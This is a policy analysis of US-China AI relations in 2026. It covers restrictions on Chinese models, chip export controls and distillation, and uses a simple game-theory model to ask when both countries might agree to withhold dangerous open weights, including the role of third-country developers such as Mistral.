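Kimi K3's release in July revived a debate in Washington about limiting the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on unnamed sources, describes several options that officials had considered earlier:

- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology without a licence;
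- issuing official warnings about the models' security;
- requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for a breach;
- using supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

Officials worried about innovation had blocked these plans. By July several of those officials had left, and others more concerned with national security had gained influence. The new approach was to discourage the use of Chinese models through government purchasing, threats to use the Entity List and publicity about security flaws. One source called it "slower and more durable" than a ban.

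The liability plan would probably have had the largest effect on ordinary businesses. A cloud company could not easily guarantee the security of a model that anyone can jailbreak, so it might have stopped hosting Chinese models. American companies could still have downloaded the weights and run them on their own machines.

The Department of Homeland Security has since ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and outside services that use its models. Agencies also cannot buy services developed with those models, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The department cited "multiple threat vectors", including the risk that sensitive data could reach China. That risk is real when an employee uses a service hosted in China. It is a weaker reason to ban a copy of a model that an agency runs on its own servers with no connection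 to DeepSeek, though that copy might still have hidden flaws.

The Chinese Commerce Ministry asked Washington to revoke the order immediately and threatened "all necessary measures." It said the order disregarded the understandings between Trump and Xi, and urged American officials to use the new AI dialogue. The order doesn't limit what DeepSeek can publish or what American developers can release, so it is weak evidence of whether either country would accept a joint rule. However, the order may make Chinese officials less willing to negotiate one.

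### Chips and distillation

On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip controls. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent such chips in other countries. American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA. Sales of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because the chips could be diverted to China. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify the end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

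The limit still allows small projects. A Chinese company that rented 330 H100 chips and ran them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need nearly five years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the most used to train any Chinese model by October. Chips twice as fast would still take more than two years. The rule therefore makes it harder for China to train frontier models, but it does not stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of those they have already trained.

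Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and violating the two countries' understandings. The timing was provocative because Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

American officials had also disagreed about how much friction with Beijing to risk. The Treasury and other departments had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department controlled the decision. Trump said there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and called both acceptable. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Officials who want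 talks with China do not necessarily want fewer controls. The Treasury under Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and VOA reported that it also directed work on the new rule with the National Security Council.

Distillation is harder to stop, because it takes only requests to services that anyone can buy. American companies would have to know who their customers are and spot suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans in June, so it would probably struggle to identify a Chinese developer hiding behind several foreign customers.

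China's Commerce Ministry responded to Bessent's talk of sanctions over distillation with its charge of "AI hegemonism". The State Department has since sanctioned five Chinese entities, but over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets rather than distillation. Linwei Ding, who founded one of the five, is a former Google engineer convicted in January of stealing the company's secrets. A ruling in August partly overturned his conviction. The ministry replied that Chinese AI companies owe their progress to long-term investment and self-reliance. This doesn't answer the American evidence on distillation, which concerns requests the companies allegedly sent to closed models.

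### What pulls Washington each way

Americans broadly support safeguards. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The poll doesn't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. The Center for American Progress sees growing public distrust of AI, often expressed as anger at data centres. It describes two recent bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to govern frontier models, but doesn't expect such laws alone to overcome the distrust.

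Fear of losing the lead has had more influence on what Trump has signed. He gave it as his reason for abandoning the May draft, and the June version cut the testing period by two thirds. The same fear is also a reason to tighten chip controls on Chinese companies. Washington can therefore get stricter with China while easing rules at home, so its many restrictions on Chinese technology are poor evidence that it would accept a release limit for American companies.

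AI companies have conflicting interests. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only if it follows a transparent process set out in law. It objected strongly when the government blocked Anthropic's models without such a process. OpenAI complied with a delay it disliked. Sacks says the leading closed developers want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sources told Axios that large AI companies or their allies had proposed limits on open-source models every few months, though none had become policy. Some large companies might therefore support a rule on open weights for commercial reasons. Nvidia and Meta, which benefit from open models, would have reason to oppose it.

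The events of June are the best guide to how the administration weighs these pressures. It acted quickly against a specific danger, even though this did serious harm to an American company, then looked for a way to restore access. It would probably do the same if an American developer were about to publish weights that officials thought could help someone shut down a power grid. It seems less likely to accept a permanent limit, which would apply before officials had identified a specific danger and could stop them from favouring speed later.

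Washington would also need a clearer legal power to carry out a joint rule on weights. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the models of concern by their technical features and publish a temporary export control on them, so that all developers would know the threshold. But American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, and a developer could argue that publishing its weights puts them outside the rules. It could also claim protection under the First Amendment, which a federal appeals court applied to computer source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Weights are a less obvious case, because people can't read them as they read code.

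A law from Congress would settle whether the department had the power to impose the restriction, but not whether the Constitution allowed it. Informal pressure would be faster and might work, as it did with OpenAI, but Beijing would have no written rule to hold Washington to, and the next president could stop applying the pressure.

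## When one side's restraint depends on the other's

Even a government with the legal power to stop its developers from publishing weights may hesitate to use that power alone. Baker and colleagues note that one-sided restraint can put a country at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. A simple game-theory model helps show when competition would block an agreement. Its figures for gains and harms are invented for illustration.

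### A game with three outcomes

Suppose American and Chinese developers have equally good models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and each government decides whether its own developers publish or withhold the weights. A country that publishes alone gains *g* in users and influence. If both publish, they split this gain and get *g*/2 each. If either publishes, each country loses *h*, because criminals anywhere can download the weights. A second publication adds no harm, since the criminals already have an equally good model. If both countries withhold, each gets 0.

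Let *g* be 4. In the tables below, Washington's result comes first in each cell. With a harm of 5, the results are:

| *h* = 5 | Beijing withholds | Beijing publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington withholds | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| Washington publishes | −1, −5 | −3, −3 |

If Washington expects Beijing to withhold, it should withhold too, because withholding then yields 0 and publishing yields −1. The same is true for Beijing, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. But if Washington expects Beijing to publish, it loses 3 by publishing and 5 by withholding, so it publishes. Mistaken fear could therefore ruin an agreement that both want. With these numbers, each government needs to think the other is at least two-thirds likely to withhold before it will withhold too, since at exactly two-thirds it loses about 1.7 on average either way. Regular talks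 and shared test results might provide that much confidence. If the harm were 8, one-third would be enough.

With a harm of 3, reassurance no longer works:

| *h* = 3 | Beijing withholds | Beijing publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington withholds | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Washington publishes | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

Now each country does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and each loses 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had withheld. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and escaping it takes enforcement. A penalty worth more than 1 would remove the incentive to publish alone.

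The other country could impose that penalty by publishing too. Once Beijing has published, Washington is better off doing the same, so its threat to do so is believable. Following through would turn Beijing's gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Washington would have to respond quickly, though. If users arrived at a steady rate, a breach would benefit the violator only if it had them to itself for more than half of the model's useful life. In practice, Washington might struggle to respond at all, because OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by keeping their weights private and wouldn't want to publish them to punish Moonshot.

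With a harm of 1, there is nothing to agree on:

| *h* = 1 | Beijing withholds | Beijing publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington withholds | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Washington publishes | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

Strong supporters of open weights believe, roughly, that both countries want to publish today's models and that both are better off when they do.

More generally, reassurance may be enough when the harm exceeds *g*. The two governments need enforcement when the harm is between *g*/2 and *g*, and they have no reason to agree when it is below *g*/2. They may also disagree about the size of the harm, since the evidence is mixed. If Washington believed the harm was 5 and Beijing believed it was 1, American reassurance would not persuade Beijing to withhold.

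Some descriptions of the AI race resemble the prisoner's dilemma. In Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which relays Chinese state media, the analyst Ma Jihua says of AI companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." He was talking about development, and the two countries would not give up the same things by limiting development as they would by limiting publication.

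### Who gives up more

Limits on publishing model weights would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies win foreign users with open weights while the leading American companies sell access. To exaggerate the difference, suppose the United States gains nothing by publishing, China gains 4, and publication harms each country by 3. Without an agreement, China publishes and ends up with 1, while the United States loses 3. China would therefore want something worth more than 1 in return for withholding its weights, and the United States would come out ahead by giving up anything it valued at less than 3.

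That leaves room for a bargain, but not much if China suffers less harm. Hackers working for Iran or Russia have more reason to attack the United States than to attack China, so suppose the harm to China is only 1. China then comes out 3 ahead by publishing, and it would demand at least as much not to publish as the United States could hope to save.

What each country would give up under a limit on AI development depends on the kind of limit. A fixed ceiling on what models can do would stop the leader first. If Chinese models were six months behind, they would reach the ceiling six months later and the American lead would be gone. A limit on the pace of development that slowed both countries equally would preserve the lead, so China would give up its chance to overtake.

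*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that this chance is improving. China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States and may find it easier to connect data centres to the grid. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown would hold China back just as these advantages began to matter.

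In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also expect Beijing to reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves China permanently second. China Books Review doubts that credible talks on controlling AI are possible until China has comparable models, as the Soviet Union had comparable weapons. But the Soviet precedent may not appeal to Beijing. The Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in Beijing at which the columnist brought up American and Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons and his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

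### Trading one limit for the other

The United States could agree to cap training in exchange for China keeping dangerous weights private. Each government would be making a concession, since the United States would lose its lead under a cap on development and China would lose its foreign users under a rule on publication.

The main trouble with this exchange is that American officials and companies want a lead but haven't decided how large it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from American policies that it is "the larger, the better." She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against limits. If she is right, American officials might never consider their lead large enough to risk, even if Beijing offered to withhold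 weights.

Beijing would also be trading a promise that anyone can check for one that is hard to check.

Exchanging delays would be simpler. American companies could hold back their strongest hosted models for, say, three months while Chinese companies held back similarly dangerous weights for just as long. ChinaTalk argues that such a delay would barely reduce the American lead. If learning from American models advances China by about six months, a six-month delay in American releases would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. American companies could meanwhile keep improving their models in private.

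Washington would therefore give up little in the exchange, but Beijing would get a poor deal. Chinese companies would lose time with foreign users and lose new American models to study, while American companies would mainly lose revenue. Beijing would probably ask for something else as well.

### What chips could buy

Computing power is the obvious thing to add to a deal on limits. According to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a Tech Trenches commentary that draws on reports by Nikkei and Reuters, Washington wanted help against AI cyberattacks and an end to distillation before the September summit, while Beijing wanted looser export controls and access to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. These demands are compatible enough for the two sides to make a trade.

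Access to chips could also make publishing open weights less attractive. The Wire China notes that Chinese policymakers value open weights partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls. A Chinese company with enough chips could serve foreign customers itself and charge them for it. If that reduced the gain from publishing from 4 to 2 while the harm stayed at 3, a country that published alone would lose 1. The game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance might be enough for both countries to hold back.

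Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, compares letting Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies with imposing strict controls. Strict controls would mean acting against smuggling and remote rental, and withdrawing permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies would have under each policy.

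| | Rental through American companies | Strict controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

So Washington would give up far more by making the concession if China continued to struggle to make its own chips, which is also when Beijing would value it most. These are projections, and even the present gap is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 times, well above Rhodium Group's figures for next year.

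Renting chips suits an agreement better than selling them, because Washington could end the rental if a Chinese company published weights the agreement prohibited, but it could not take back chips already sold. Baker and colleagues add that if inspectors could verify how exported chips were used, American companies might sell more of them without sacrificing the security aims of export controls.

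### The case against paying in chips

Washington has already sold some of this leverage. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain advanced chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it approved the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Neither concession required Chinese developers to withhold a model. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return for the December deal and that China didn't want the chips.

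Beijing's conduct since then partly supports the complaint. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report that Tech Trenches cites. None had shipped, and Beijing told the companies to pause their orders and use Chinese chips. But Chinese companies still rent American chips in Southeast Asia, so they want the computing power even if their government would prefer that they go without it.

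High-bandwidth memory might be a better offer, because Chinese manufacturers could put it in their own chips. But it would also help China stop relying on American suppliers, and Washington would then have nothing left to withhold. The concessions Beijing wants most are therefore likely to be the hardest for Washington to reverse.

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports critics' warning that conditional chip sales could lead American companies to finance the Chinese AI that later makes them obsolete. Such sales also conflict with Amodei's plan for slowing down, which depends on strict chip controls. Washington can't offer China chips as an incentive while withholding the same chips to slow its progress. The conflict is smaller for a bargain over weights alone, since Washington wouldn't have to slow its own developers, but the extra computing power would still help Chinese companies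 train stronger models.

Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", or holding it back, unless it accepts mutual limits. In the game, a believable threat of a loss greater than 1 works as well as a payment, and nobody loses anything if the threat isn't carried out. But China can retaliate. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington must "tread carefully" because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths. He adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. A threat that led to a trade war could harm both countries more than the weights would.

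Washington could instead offer supervised use of a closed model. China Books Review suggests letting some important Chinese companies have their software checked with Anthropic's Mythos, and would make deeper cooperation depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace. Anthropic could stop at any time, which is the same advantage that renting chips has. But Beijing would have to let an American company search for weaknesses in the code of its banks or telephone networks. That seems unlikely when, according to MacCarthy, the authorities have told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models because they fear American surveillance.

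### Mistral and other outsiders

The game has only two players, but developers in other countries can also publish models. Suppose the harm is 5 and both governments are content to withhold. If a company in a third country publishes an equally good model, the United States and China each lose 5 whatever they do. The agreement then serves no purpose, because withholding no longer prevents the harm and publishing would still win some users.

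Mistral tested this possibility in October. The French company offered a preview of its Large 4 model through an API on 6 October and promised to publish the weights on the 27th, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral promotes it for finding and fixing software flaws. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks but admits that it could make real attacks easier.

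Large 4 did not make Chinese restraint pointless, because the best Chinese models are stronger. Mistral's own model card places Chinese open-weight models ahead on Artificial Analysis' index. Large 4 was also behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in early results on a programming test, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. A joint rule could still have prevented harm if it covered only models more dangerous than Large 4. But Mistral will publish stronger models, and each could raise the level below which American and Chinese restraint achieves nothing. A workable agreement would probably let both countries publish anything no more dangerous than the best model already available from other countries.

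Washington has some power over such a company through chips. Mistral trained Large 4 in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and compressed versions run on four to eight chips of the same generation. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using access as leverage. But Mistral already has its chips in its own European data centres, so a new restriction would affect only later models, and it would also hurt an ally. Mistral's backers include Samsung and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need for advanced chips, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*.

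A country that lost access to Nvidia's chips could turn to Huawei, which has already bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government. This is one way an agreement with China would increase American influence, because Beijing could promise not to supply developers that Washington had cut off. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to be more than a limited alternative, with or without such a promise.

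The United States and China have less leverage through hosting. Washington could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model and forbid American cloud companies to run it, but it couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded. Mistral runs its models on its own servers and also hosts other developers' models, beginning in August with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A European customer could therefore use a Chinese model through Mistral even if every American cloud company refused to run it. China has even less control over foreign hosts, although it could tell Chinese cloud companies not to offer a model.

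Pressure could also make open weights more popular. MacCarthy thinks Washington would struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models after it showed in June that it could switch off American ones. Mistral sells its model partly on the fear of being cut off. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, says in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He means this to reassure customers, though he accepts that anyone else can use the model too.

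Europe is more likely to accept a rule that requires testing and delay. Mistral gave cybersecurity experts and state authorities a version of Large 4 with fewer safeguards before it published the weights, and the public preview lasted three weeks. The European Union already has a law on general-purpose models, and its exemptions for open models don't apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", though Mistral's documents don't make clear whether Large 4 is one. The EU could adopt the same tests as Washington and Beijing without giving up European open models. Europe would find a ban much harder to accept, because it would take away Mistral's main advantage over its American rivals at the demand of two governments that had excluded Europe from their talks.
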